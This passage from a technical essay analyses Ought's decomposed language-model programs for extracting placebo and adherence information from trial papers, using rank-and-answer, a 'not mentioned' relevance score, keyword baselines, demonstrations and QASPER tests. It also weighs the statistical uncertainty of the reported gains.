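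Many newer research tools are for agents, systems in which a model chooses its own next step. Ought's developers wrote the steps themselves, so they knew roughly what each trace should look like. An agent may take a different route each time, so the reader has to work out what it did before looking for the mistake. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing a scientific agent's steps as a graph that grows while the agent works. Experts with backgrounds in AI, neuroscience and biology reported that the graph helped them understand the agent's work, but this doesn't show that they found more errors.

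*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tests this more directly, with a viewer for coding agents called VibeTrace. Twenty people with experience of coding agents looked at ten traces from real sessions and answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong, or why. Some traces appeared in VibeTrace and others in the ordinary terminal display of OpenCode, a coding agent. People answered more accurately and faster with VibeTrace.

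This evidence is useful because Ought had reported only that it found ICE helpful in practice, and Reppert and colleagues didn't compare ICE with plain logs. Still, finding an unknown fault in a long trace is harder than answering a multiple-choice question, where the reader has a short list of possible answers. The study doesn't measure how much a viewer helps with finding such faults.

Other viewers display the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a study with 18 people, *ReTrace* (2025) found that interactive diagrams of this text improved comprehension and reduced perceived workload compared with the raw text. The diagrams don't show whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote.

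Some tools also let the developer intervene. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes several, including AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues built in 2025 for teams of agents. With it, a developer can edit a message between agents or reset the team. Changing a suspect message and seeing whether the result changes gives better evidence about the cause of an error than reading the original trace alone.

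## Repairing a program by copying how an expert reads: the placebo case

The traces had shown Ought's developers that the baseline missed so many placebos because it read only one paragraph of each paper, usually the wrong one. They wanted a program that would find the evidence more reliably without reporting placebos that didn't exist. To design it, they looked at how they themselves decided whether a trial used a placebo.

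Reppert and colleagues noticed that almost every paper in their development set clearly described the trial's arms. If there was a placebo, one arm was usually easy to identify as the placebo arm, so finding the arms was nearly enough to tell whether the trial used one. The researchers also noticed that many paragraphs in the same paper could contain evidence about a placebo, and that this evidence sometimes conflicted. A careful reader could check what each paragraph implied and then weigh the answers together.

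The developers turned each observation into one of the program's two branches, and added a final step that describes the placebo.

### Rank-and-answer

Several parts of the program share a subtask that Reppert and colleagues call *rank-and-answer*. Like the baseline, it finds relevant text and then answers from it, but does both steps differently.

The baseline's ranker scored each paragraph separately. Rank-and-answer has the language model compare two paragraphs at a time and pick the one that better answers the question. It repeats this until it has identified the best few paragraphs, then has the model answer from all of them, whereas the baseline's answer could use only one.

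Comparing two paragraphs can be easier for a model than scoring one, because it has both texts and doesn't have to place either on a scale. It needn't take many more calls, either. A paper with 80 paragraphs has 3,160 possible pairs, but a knockout tournament finds the best paragraph in 79 comparisons and the top three with about a dozen more. Scoring every paragraph takes 80 calls. The main drawback is that a tournament takes longer. A program can score all 80 paragraphs at once, but the tournament needs seven rounds, each of which depends on the one before. The method also relies on the model being consistent. If it picks paragraph A over B, B over C and C over A, the winner depends on which pair it compares first.

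### The program step by step

In outline, the final program works like this:

1. Classify the trial from its arms.
   - Use rank-and-answer to list the arms.
   - Use rank-and-answer again to describe each arm, this time looking for paragraphs about that arm.
   - Give the model the names and descriptions, and ask whether the trial used a placebo. The model has to explain its reasoning first, and answer "unclear" if it isn't sure.
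   - If one of the arms looks like a placebo, ask whether participants could tell which arm they were in. If they could, change the verdict to "unclear".
2. Classify the trial from its paragraphs.
   - Show the model each paragraph separately and ask whether, based on that paragraph, the trial used a placebo. The model again reasons before it answers.
   - If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the verdict is "no". Failing that, if any paragraph indicates a placebo, the verdict is "yes". If neither is true, the verdict is "no".
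3. Combine the two verdicts. The result is "yes" if either branch returned "yes" and the other doesn't contradict it. Otherwise it is "no".
4. Use rank-and-answer to describe the placebo.

The question of whether participants could tell arises because a placebo is supposed to stop people from knowing whether they are getting the real treatment, and a dummy pill that everyone recognises fails to do that. An expert would apply the same reasoning to the trial with the "daily placebo" mentioned earlier. Its researchers reported that people taking the drug were at least as likely to guess that they were on the placebo as on the drug, which is good evidence that the placebo worked.

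In the paragraph branch, the order of the rule matters because a clear statement that everyone knew who was getting which treatment should outweigh a passing mention of placebos, which might refer to another study. The last part of the rule treats silence as "no", which is reasonable because researchers who used a placebo nearly always said so.

The rule is fragile, though, because a single wrong "no" overrides any number of correct "yes" answers. Suppose a paper has 80 paragraphs, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "no" for each one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

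1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55

so the program would miss more than half of all placebos. If the chance per paragraph is 0.1%, it would miss about 8%. The program therefore works only if the model reliably answers "unclear" for the many paragraphs that have nothing to do with placebos.

### The azithromycin trial

Reppert and colleagues illustrate the program with a simplified run on *Azithromycin to Reduce Childhood Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018), which the ICE tutorial also uses as its example. The trial team randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either azithromycin, an antibiotic, or a placebo for their young children. Childhood mortality was 13.5% lower in the communities that received azithromycin.

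The arms branch starts by looking for paragraphs that name the arms. In one comparison, the model chooses between paragraph 7, which says that programs against the eye disease trachoma have distributed 600 million doses of azithromycin, and paragraph 12, which describes how the researchers assigned communities to azithromycin or placebo. Both mention the drug, but only paragraph 12 names the arms, and the model picks it. From this paragraph, it correctly lists the arms as "Azithromycin, Placebo".

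The program then describes each arm. Some communities were assigned to receive the antibiotic, and the others to receive the "vehicle" of the azithromycin suspension, meaning the liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle. With these descriptions in the prompt, the model correctly answers that the trial used a placebo.

The follow-up question is whether participants can tell which arm they're in, and the model wrongly answers yes. Keenan and colleagues write that participants, observers and investigators didn't know who was getting which treatment. The bottles and labels were the same for both arms. The researchers assigned each community one of ten letters, five for azithromycin and five for the placebo, and only key trial staff knew which were which. In the manuscript version, *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (2018), they add that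 the placebo looked identical to the drug.

Since this was a follow-up to the question about the arms, the model's prompt apparently still included "identical bottle". That should have been reason enough to doubt that participants could tell. But the simplified prompts don't include the sentence where the researchers directly state that participants didn't know. An obvious repair would be to use rank-and-answer here too, so the model could answer from that passage.

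Because of the mistake, the arms branch returns "unclear". The paragraph branch reaches the paragraph about the bottles and labels, and the model correctly answers that there was a placebo. No paragraph indicates otherwise, so this branch returns "yes". "Unclear" doesn't contradict "yes", and the program's final answer is correct.

Rank-and-answer also correctly describes the placebo as the vehicle of the suspension, with the same bottle and label as the azithromycin. This is almost word for word the gold standard answer.

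### Why the arms branch added so little

The traces had shown that the arms branch ended at "unclear" whenever it tentatively found a placebo. Almost all the improvement in classification came from the paragraph branch.

According to the published rules, repairing the question about participants couldn't have changed any classification. The table shows the program's final answer for each combination of verdicts.

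| Verdict from the arms | Paragraph verdict is "yes" | Paragraph verdict is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Unclear | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

The first two rows are identical, so the final answer would have been the same if the arms branch had correctly returned "yes" for the azithromycin trial instead of "unclear". The arms branch can only change the answer by returning "no", which blocks a "yes" from the paragraph branch. This might prevent a false positive, but it can't find a placebo that the paragraph branch missed.

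This is because the paragraph branch never returns "unclear". It returns "no" both when a paragraph rules out a placebo and when no paragraph contains useful information. If it returned "unclear" in the second case, a "yes" from the arms branch could decide the answer, and the question about participants would be worth repairing. A developer who reads only the model's replies can easily miss this kind of problem, because the fault is in the ordinary code that combines them.

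The arms branch also required many model calls. For a trial with two arms, it ranks the paragraphs three times, once to list the arms and once to describe each one. With 80 paragraphs, that takes at least 237 comparisons, about three times as many calls as the entire paragraph branch. Reppert and colleagues didn't report a score for the program without the arms branch, but the traces suggest that removing it would have lost very little.

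The arms branch was the closer of the two to how an expert reads. An expert finds the description of the arms, works out what each group received and considers whether the blinding succeeded. The other branch asked of every paragraph whether it indicates a placebo, which hardly anyone would do when reading a paper. A computer can do this easily, and it fixes the baseline's fault of picking the wrong paragraph, because the program no longer has to pick one.

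In a trial of an oxytocin nasal spray, for example, the baseline selected a passage about the limits of the researchers' "placebo-controlled" approach and failed to conclude that there was a placebo. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers wrote that 39 participants had taken a spray containing every ingredient except the oxytocin. The paragraph branch would have shown the model this passage, however low a ranker scored it.

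Copying an expert was still useful, because the developers got the idea for both branches by reading papers and thinking about how they reached their own answers. But an expert's method reflects what is easy for a person, such as skipping most of the text and noticing when something doesn't make sense. Some of those steps may be hard for a model, and it may not need some of the shortcuts.

### Results

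Reppert and colleagues compared five programs on the test set. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Program | Correctly classified, out of 48 trials | Correctly described, out of 20 placebos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Select-then-generate baseline | 34 (71%) | 5 (25%) |
| Baseline with "not mentioned" selection | 31 (65%) | 2 (10%) |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 33 (69%) | 6 (30%) |
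| Keyword rules | 45 (94%) | 2 (10%) |
| Final program | 47 (98%) | 13 (65%) |

The final program made one classification mistake, compared with the baseline's 14. It also described eight more placebos correctly. Most of the baseline's failures to describe a placebo happened because it had not detected one, so better classification gave the final program many more chances to describe placebos.

The final program still got seven placebo descriptions wrong. It misclassified only one trial, so in at least six of those seven cases it recognised that there was a placebo but didn't describe it correctly. A developer who wanted to improve the program further would start with the traces for those descriptions.

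The baseline correctly described five of the six placebos it detected (83%), while the final program correctly described 13 of the 19 or 20 it detected (about two thirds). The baseline's higher rate doesn't mean that its method of writing descriptions was better, because the papers it described were probably easier. It attempted a description only when the placebo was clear from its top paragraph, whereas the final program also had to describe placebos in papers where the details were scattered.

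The main reason for using rank-and-answer here is that details can be scattered across paragraphs, as in the trial with the daily placebo, and a program that answers from one paragraph can't combine them.

"Not mentioned" selection replaces the baseline's ranker with text-davinci-002 itself. Reppert and colleagues describe its performance on this task as similar to the baseline's, though it got three fewer answers right in each column. Using a more capable model to choose the text wasn't enough to repair the program.

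### Filling the prompt with the paper

As a much simpler alternative, Reppert and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 as much of the paper as would fit in its 4,096-token limit, asked it directly whether the study was placebo-controlled and told it to think step by step. They then asked it to sum up with "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", and finally to describe the placebo in one sentence.

This program did about as well as the baseline, classifying one fewer trial correctly and describing one more placebo. That wasn't a bad result for a program that needs only three calls per paper, while the final program needs several hundred for a paper with 80 paragraphs. But the final program did far better on both parts of the task.

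The token limit may explain some of this. It allowed only about 3,000 words, including the model's instructions and answers, so the model would miss a description that came late in a long paper. But the azithromycin paper describes the placebo about a thousand words in, well within the limit. With other papers like this one, the model may have had the right passage in its prompt and failed to use it. Reppert and colleagues don't separate these two causes. Their comparison shows that the final program beat a 2022 model that could see part of a paper, but not how the program would compare with a model that can read and use the entire paper.

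Accuracy aside, they also point out that if the model answers from thousands of words at once, nobody knows which passage it relied on, so checking the answer may mean searching the paper. In the final program, a user who doubts a "yes" can look up the paragraphs that produced it and read the model's reason for each.

### Keyword rules

The success of the paragraph branch made the developers wonder whether the task needed a language model at all. They wrote a program that only searches for words:

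1. If the paper contains words like "open-label", which means that participants knew what they were getting, answer "no placebo".
2. Otherwise, if it contains words like "placebo", answer "placebo" and copy the first sentence with such a word as the description.
3. If it contains none of these words, answer "no placebo".

These rules classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, two fewer than the final program. They make no model calls, run almost instantly and give the same answer every time.

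The word-matching program has the same structure as the paragraph branch, which has a language model interpret each paragraph. Both look first for evidence against a placebo, then for evidence of one, and answer "no" if they find neither. The main difference is how they read the text. For most of these papers, the choice of method made no difference because the researchers stated plainly what they had done.

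This makes the jump from 71% to 98% weaker evidence for decomposition. The baseline was a general program for answering any question about a paper, and it did badly on a question that a few rules could nearly solve. Most of the improvement came from checking the whole paper for explicit statements about placebos, which a word search can also do. Ought deliberately picked an easy task, and the classification part turned out to be even easier than it would have seemed from comparing only language model programs.

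Some sentences do require more than a word search. In the trial with a waiting list, a search for "placebo" would wrongly count the remark that there was no placebo, but a model that reads the whole sentence can understand it. Researchers may also use other words for a placebo. Reppert and colleagues quote a trial of electromagnetic therapy in which participants used an active device and a "sham" one in separate treatment periods. The sham device fits the paper's definition of a placebo, but the rules could miss it if their developer didn't think to include "sham".

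The keyword program did much worse on descriptions, getting only two of 20 right. It had misclassified three trials, so at least 15 of its 18 failures came from papers where it had correctly detected the placebo but copied an inadequate sentence. In the azithromycin paper, for example, the first sentence containing "placebo" is in the abstract, where the researchers explain that they assigned communities to the antibiotic or a placebo. They don't describe what the placebo contained until much later, after the word has appeared several times.

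A sensible program might therefore use keyword rules to decide whether there was a placebo and rank-and-answer to describe it. Judging by the results for the separate parts, this could be nearly as accurate as Ought's program with far fewer calls, though Reppert and colleagues didn't test this combination.

Ought replied that the keyword rules, despite their success, wouldn't carry over to harder and vaguer questions. Its example was adherence, which researchers describe in many different ways. In one paper, all the adolescents "completed all 3 study visits". Keenan and colleagues report that azithromycin reached about 90% of the children it was meant for. Neither statement contains the words "adherence" or "compliance". A longer list of keywords would find more such statements, but also irrelevant passages. For instance, researchers in a malaria trial mentioned a 10% loss to follow-up only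 as an allowance when calculating how many children to recruit.

This reply is plausible, but Ought supported it with examples and didn't report a score for keyword rules on adherence. The best evidence for it comes from the placebo results, where the rules worked well for a question that researchers answer in standard words but failed when the answer required finding and combining details.

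## Repairs that carry over to other questions: participant flow and language-processing papers

Elicit had about 20 preset questions about papers and also let users type their own, so Ought couldn't write a special program for each question as it had for placebos. For the participant flow task, Reppert and colleagues kept the baseline's two steps, selection and generation, and looked for improvements to each that would work for almost any question. They then tried the best version on papers from another field.

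They began with selection, which had caused all 51 of the baseline's false negatives on adherence. They measured this step separately by comparing the paragraphs a program picked with those marked in the answer key. *Recall* is the share of marked paragraphs that the program picked, and *precision* is the share of picked paragraphs that were marked. F1 combines the two, as it does for the words in an answer. On adherence, the baseline had a recall of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.10.

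### Training a classifier on a few examples

The first repair was to *fine-tune* a classifier, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Ought wanted to be able to repeat this for new questions with at most a few hours of an expert's time. It used T-Few, a method that Haokun Liu and colleagues published in 2022. T-Few leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small set of numbers that strengthen or weaken some of the signals inside it. Several tasks can therefore share one copy of the model, each with its own set of numbers. Liu and colleagues suggested that 20 training examples could be enough.

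Most paragraphs in a paper have nothing to do with adherence, so finding good examples by hand is slow. Ought had several weaker classifiers, including monoT5, search thousands of papers, and experts checked the paragraphs that all the classifiers picked. Paragraphs the experts confirmed as relevant became positive examples, and the rest became "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't. This method misses relevant paragraphs that the weaker classifiers overlook, so Reppert and colleagues expected the new model to have trouble with those. Fine-tuning on the examples still raised the model's accuracy at selecting text about adherence from 72% to 94% on held-out data.

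The developers also tried to make the classifier less strict, because most of the remaining failures on their development papers came from passages it had missed, and the generation step worked fairly well even with some irrelevant text. They had the model judge each sentence with its paragraph as context, and kept the paragraph if any sentence passed. They also tried wording the question in several ways and keeping a paragraph if it passed under any wording.

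Rules like these keep more of the relevant paragraphs but also more of the irrelevant ones. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will keep about 11% of irrelevant six-sentence paragraphs.

Fine-tuning T0-3B, a fairly small language model, raised F1 for adherence paragraphs from the baseline's 0.10 to 0.77. But each new question needs its own data and training, and a bare yes or no is hard to check. Reppert and colleagues said they would consider fine-tuning again for tasks that are hard to describe but easy to collect examples for, or where a small model would save computing costs. They didn't report how much the classifier improved the program's final answers.

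### Prompts that imitate a textbook

A developer can write a better prompt for each subtask instead of training a model. Reppert and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 did better when the prompt looked like a kind of text that is usually careful and correct. One of their prompts imitates a textbook on judging medical studies. It contains excerpts from four papers, each with an explanation of what it shows about adherence, and then presents the new paper as the fifth exercise. They found that the model made things up less often with this prompt, probably because a textbook answer rarely goes beyond the facts in the exercise.

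Another prompt imitates a post on a statistics forum to get the model to do calculations. In one of its examples, 9 of 108 participants in a trial dropped out, so 91.7% completed it, but those using the active device attended only 80% of their planned sessions on average. The answer in the example gives both figures because "adherence" could mean either.

Writing these prompts takes a different skill from labelling data, and each subtask needs a new one. Ought didn't evaluate them systematically. It wanted methods that worked for any question, and it expected later models, better trained to follow instructions, to need this kind of imitation less.

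### The "not mentioned" score

The third method needs neither training nor a special prompt. When the baseline's generation step received a paragraph that didn't answer the question, its output usually indicated this. Ought realized it could use this ability for selection too.

The program gives text-davinci-002 the usual generation prompt with a single paragraph, followed by the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The model doesn't write anything. It only reports how likely it would have been to write each token of that sentence, given everything before it. If the sentence has t tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities, the paragraph's score is

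score = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t)

The program averages the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A high score means that the model was likely to write "not mentioned", so the paragraph is probably irrelevant. A low score means that the model was more likely to write something else, probably an answer.

For example, suppose the question is how well participants kept to a course of tablets. Both of these paragraphs and their numbers are invented:

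- "The hospital's ethics committee approved the study in March." The average log-probability is −0.1, so the score is e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90. The paragraph is probably irrelevant.
- "Of the 60 patients given tablets, 54 took every dose." The average is −1.2, so the score is e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30. The program should keep this paragraph.

The score is a geometric average of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, not the probability that a paragraph is irrelevant. If the sentence has 11 tokens, about one per word, a score of 0.90 means that the model had a one-in-three chance of writing exactly that sentence. The chance falls to 1% at a score of 0.66 and to about two in a million at 0.30. Most of the sentence is easy to predict once the model has started it, so the average can stay high even when the model would almost never have started it. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the sentence is the same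 for every paragraph, but a developer can't assume that 0.5 is a sensible cutoff.

Ought's simplest version answered from the one paragraph with the lowest score. Keeping every paragraph that scored below a threshold, in the paper's order, worked better. With a threshold of 0.6, the program would keep the invented paragraph about tablets and drop the one about the ethics committee. Ought chose its threshold by trying different values, slightly favouring recall over precision, and used the same one for all its questions. If the selected paragraphs didn't fit into the prompt, the program could leave out the ones with the worst scores.

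Recall on adherence rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Some of this increase came from keeping more paragraphs, but the new score also seemed better than monoT5 at distinguishing passages with similar wording. MonoT5 often selected a paragraph that discussed adherence in the wrong trial arm. In many of these cases, the new score correctly ranked a paragraph about the right arm higher, even if that paragraph mentioned adherence only indirectly.

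The score also makes it easy to investigate a surprising choice. The developer can look at the most likely answer other than "not mentioned" to see what the model treated as relevant. The main drawback is that scoring requires one call to a large model for every paragraph. The model's provider also has to report probabilities for text that the developer supplies.

Newer services provide a similar number directly. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, can return the probability that a statement is true, but doesn't write text. OpenAI announced the general release of its own service for questions with a limited set of answers in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) tested both on 300 scientific claims. An ordinary search model first found 50 documents for each claim, and the services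 then rated whether each document helped to assess the claim. On average, the search model alone put 72% of the relevant documents in the top five. Reordering the results raised this to 80% with OpenAI's service and 83% with Jev.

These checks are cheap. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) made 346,009 requests for less than $10. At that price, checking all 80 paragraphs of a paper would cost less than a quarter of a cent, although long paragraphs might cost more than the texts in their tests.

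A developer would still have to choose a threshold using papers with known answers. Tatar and Şener didn't test whether the probabilities were accurate, for instance whether about 70% of the documents rated 0.7 were relevant. OpenAI's service also gave many documents a score of exactly zero. Those scores are good enough for discarding documents, but they can't be used to rank them if the threshold turns out to be too strict.

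Preliminary tests in *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) suggest that comparing a model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" works better than asking it to write down a relevance score from 0 to 10. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the yes-or-no tests used models made specifically for ranking.

### Pruning the selection

The new selection step picked a lot of irrelevant text. In the task of naming a paper's experiments, only about one in seven of the selected paragraphs was relevant (a precision of 0.14). Ought tried to fix this with *pruning*, an extra step in which the model looks at all the selected paragraphs together and keeps only those needed to answer the question. Comparing the paragraphs can reveal that two repeat each other, or that one answers the question much better than the rest.

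On the experiments task, pruning roughly doubled precision to 0.29 but reduced recall from 0.77 to 0.54. F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and the share of correct final answers rose from 55% to 60%. Final answers got worse on the other two tasks. Reppert and colleagues also tried giving the model examples or having it reason step by step before pruning, but the results were still only moderately promising.

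F1 isn't a very good guide here because it gives precision and recall equal weight. The generation step can often ignore a paragraph it doesn't need, but it can't recover one that pruning has removed.

### Adding missing context

The baseline's generation step answered only 77% of the adherence questions correctly even with perfect selection, so Ought also looked for ways to improve generation. One problem was missing context, as in the paragraphs that listed trial arms but not the trial they belonged to.

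*Decontextualization* rewrites a paragraph so that it makes sense by itself. Ought's prompt shows the model how to take information from earlier text and add it in square brackets. In the simplest example, the earlier text says that Lisa loves practical jokes, and "But sometimes she goes too far" becomes "But sometimes she [Lisa] goes too far." The brackets let a reader distinguish the model's additions from the original words.

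Real papers need longer additions. In the last example in the prompt, a 30-word sentence about an anti-poverty program gains another 46 words in brackets. Additions like this quickly use up space in a 4,096-token prompt. The earlier text in that example also contains bracketed additions, which suggests that the program used its own rewrites as context for later paragraphs. If so, one wrong addition could spread through the paper. Ought checked some of the rewrites in ICE but didn't measure how accurate they were.

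The added context helped the program name experiments. It didn't help with adherence, because most statements about adherence were already clear and the additions mainly confused the model. *ConTra* (2026) describes a similar problem in document search, where surrounding text can bring in competing names and topics. In a medical paper, for instance, bracketed text might mention a different trial arm from the one in the question.

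The missing information may also be outside the preceding paragraphs. *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (2023) analyzes where readers would have to look to understand short extracts from papers. The surrounding paragraph was enough for 20.8% of the extracts, and the paragraph or the abstract was enough for 51.1%. For 14.8%, the necessary context was in a cited paper, which Ought's program couldn't see.

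Later work on search gives further reason for caution. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) tested adding context to the numerical representations that a search system uses to compare passages. This improved most searches across many documents. But performance fell by almost 11% when the system had to find a paragraph within one document, as Ought's program did, possibly because paragraphs from the same document are harder to tell apart when they share some context. Ought added context to the text itself, and for the generation step, so its program may have been less affected.

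A simpler option is to add to each paragraph the headings it appears under. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, passages cut at section boundaries and labelled with their headings were slightly easier to find than fixed-length passages with model-written context, in both Wikipedia articles and QASPER papers. To check that the headings themselves mattered, the researchers also tried headings from unrelated documents, and the real ones worked better. ICE already stores the section each paragraph comes from, so a developer could try this without extra model calls.

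### Showing the model what a good answer looks like

Missing detail was a more common problem than missing context. For one trial in nursing homes, the model answered that "both groups had good compliance with all products in each nursing home" but left out how much of the supplement people consumed.

The prompt already included an instruction to report everything in the excerpt about the answer. Ought added *demonstrations* to the prompt instead of writing a longer instruction. Each had a question, a supporting paragraph and the answer an expert wrote from it. With demonstrations, the program's answer was "Compliance with oral supplementation was good, and daily intake averaged about 400 kcal".

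Demonstrations can also convey background knowledge that would be hard to put into rules. The expert doesn't need to know anything about language models or how the program works. Once an answer key includes the supporting passages, the developer can build the prompts from it automatically. Ought chose demonstrations at random from its development papers, and even these improved the answers on every task. But demonstrations take up space in the prompt, which leaves less room for the new paper if the model has a short token limit.

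Ought also tried adding negative demonstrations, in which the right answer was "not mentioned". To make these, it assumed that any paragraph the expert hadn't marked was irrelevant. That assumption was often wrong, since an expert who has found one good passage may not mark others that contain the same information. The negative demonstrations sometimes taught the model to overlook real evidence, and Ought got better results with positive ones alone.

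Newer models may need demonstrations less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples gave strong models little or no advantage on maths problems. But a maths problem usually makes clear what kind of answer it needs, unlike "How well did participants adhere to the treatment?" A developer using a current model could first try an instruction such as "include any figures", and add demonstrations if the answers still don't match the expert's.

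### Which repairs helped

The table shows the share of correct final answers for each program that Reppert and colleagues tested on participant flow. "New selection" means selection with the "not mentioned" score.

| Program | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Select-then-generate baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
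| New selection, demonstrations for selection | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| New selection, demonstrations for selection, pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| New selection, demonstrations for generation | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| New selection, decontextualization | 65% | 75% | 54% |

Every program below the second row uses the new selection, so the second row is the right comparison for judging what another repair added. Reppert and colleagues instead compare decontextualization with the original baseline, and write that it improved results from 40% to 65% on experiments and from 55% to 75% on arms. But the new selection alone reached 55% on experiments and 78% on arms. Adding decontextualization to it gained 10 points on experiments but lost 3 on arms and 7 on adherence.

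Demonstrations for generation hold up much better. They added 15 points on experiments, 8 on arms and 9 on adherence, and were the only repair that improved on the new selection for all three. Reppert and colleagues credit them with raising adherence from 53% to 70%, but about half of that gain came from the new selection.

The new selection found over eight times as many relevant adherence paragraphs as the baseline but produced only about 11 more correct answers out of 135. Demonstrations then added about 13 more. This fits the oracle selection result, which had shown that both steps needed repairs.

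Good repairs can also work badly together. Demonstrations for selection and pruning each improved the results for experiments, but together they scored 55%, no better than the new selection alone. On arms, each repair lowered the score somewhat, and the two together lowered it from 78% to 56%, almost back to the original baseline. On adherence, the combination did slightly better than either repair alone but worse than the program without them.

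Reppert and colleagues don't explain this, but there are at least two possible reasons. A relevant paragraph has to pass both steps, so losses can accumulate. If each step keeps 80% of the relevant paragraphs and the two steps make mistakes independently, 64% will be left. Adding demonstrations to the selection prompt also changes the probabilities of the "not mentioned" sentence, so a threshold that worked without them may be too strict or too loose. A developer should therefore add one repair at a time, rerun the whole program, and compare it with the previous version.

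Some of the differences in the table may be only one or two answers. Reppert and colleagues list 50 items each for experiments and arms, but neither 55% nor 75% of 50 is a whole number. The scores for experiments are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if there were only 20 items. In that case, pruning would have improved the score by one answer.

### The adherence errors that remained

The best program still got 40 of the 135 adherence answers wrong:

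- In 18 cases, it answered "not mentioned" even though the paper had the information.
- In 12 cases, it gave an answer although the paper had no information about adherence.
- In 6 cases, it included irrelevant information.
- In 4 cases, it answered a different question.

False negatives had fallen from 51 to 18, and the program no longer made up facts or left out important details. But false positives had risen from 6 to 12. The baseline had rarely answered from the wrong text because it often answered "not mentioned". The new program read more paragraphs and answered more often, so it had more opportunities to mistake something else for adherence.

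The four answers to the wrong question were a new kind of error. In the two-hour alcohol study, for example, the expert inferred that adherence was probably 100%, but the program only described the procedure, including that everyone was sober at the start. More paragraphs wouldn't necessarily have helped it make that inference.

The best program was right about 67 (85%) of the 79 arms without adherence information. It answered correctly for only about 28 (half) of the 56 arms that had this information. The baseline could have answered at most five of those 56 correctly, so this is still a big improvement. But anyone using the program to find out how well participants followed their treatment would still have had to check the paper whenever the program answered "not mentioned".

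### Trying the same program on another field

Reppert and colleagues then tested the program, without changing its steps, on 100 of QASPER's 5,049 questions about language-processing papers. The demonstrations were other randomly chosen QASPER questions, with their supporting paragraphs and answers.

| Program | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Select-then-generate baseline | 38% | 15% |
| New selection | 55% | 21% |
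| New selection, pruning | 53% | 20% |
| New selection, demonstrations for generation | 69% | 32% |

Both main repairs carried over. With the new selection, the program answered 17 more questions correctly, and with demonstrations it answered another 14. This is encouraging because the developers had worked out the repairs on medical trials, where they asked the same few questions about every paper. Most QASPER questions make sense only for a particular paper, so a program can't do well by learning what a typical answer to one question looks like.

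For the same reason, the demonstrations probably helped mainly by showing the model how to answer. A random question about another paper can't supply the facts, but it can show how long an answer should be and which details to include. The F1 scores support this explanation. The demonstrations added fewer correct answers than the new selection did, but they raised F1 by 11 points rather than 6. The program's answers had become closer to the experts' in wording as well as meaning.

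According to Reppert and colleagues, the programs ranked in the same order on QASPER as on participant flow. That is true for the questions about arms and adherence, but not for those about experiments, where pruning improved the score. On QASPER, pruning lowered the score by only two questions, too few to tell whether it did any harm. The other three programs ranked in the same order on all four kinds of question.

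Still, a repair that works in two fields can fail on another question. On the placebo task, the same "not mentioned" score did slightly worse than the baseline's ranker. A developer adapting the program to a new kind of question would need to test both the old and new selection methods on a few dozen papers with known answers before choosing one. If the answer key also marks the supporting passages, those papers can also supply the demonstrations, as long as the developer sets other papers aside for the final test.

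## How far the reported gains can be trusted

### What 20 placebos can show

The share of placebos described correctly rose from 25% to 65%, or from 5 to 13 out of 20. With so few cases, neither percentage is a precise estimate of how the program would do on other papers.

A confidence interval gives a sense of the uncertainty. If a program gets a share p of n cases right, the 95% Wilson interval has the limits

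(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The intervals are 11% to 47% for the baseline and 43% to 82% for the final program. Combining them gives a range of about 9 to 62 percentage points for the improvement. The final program was very probably better, but these results don't justify expecting a gain of 40 points on a new set of papers.

Many researchers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is reliable only for large samples. It gives an impossible range of 94% to 102% for the final program's 47 correct classifications out of 48, while the Wilson interval is 89% to 99.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated results with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend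 Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method.

Reppert and colleagues give p = 0.025 for the improvement in descriptions. If the two programs were equally good, in other words, a difference this large would turn up about 2.5% of the time. The figure matches Fisher's exact test, which treats the programs as if they had worked on different papers. But both programs tried to describe the same 20 placebos, so a better test uses only the placebos that one program got right and the other got wrong. The published totals allow several possibilities, including these:

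| Only the baseline was right | Only the final program was right | p |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.10 |

The first row is perhaps the most likely, because the baseline probably succeeded only on easy papers. Results for each paper would settle this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question whenever possible, because the same questions are usually hard for both, so pairing the results makes the comparison more precise without requiring more data.

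### Answers from the same paper

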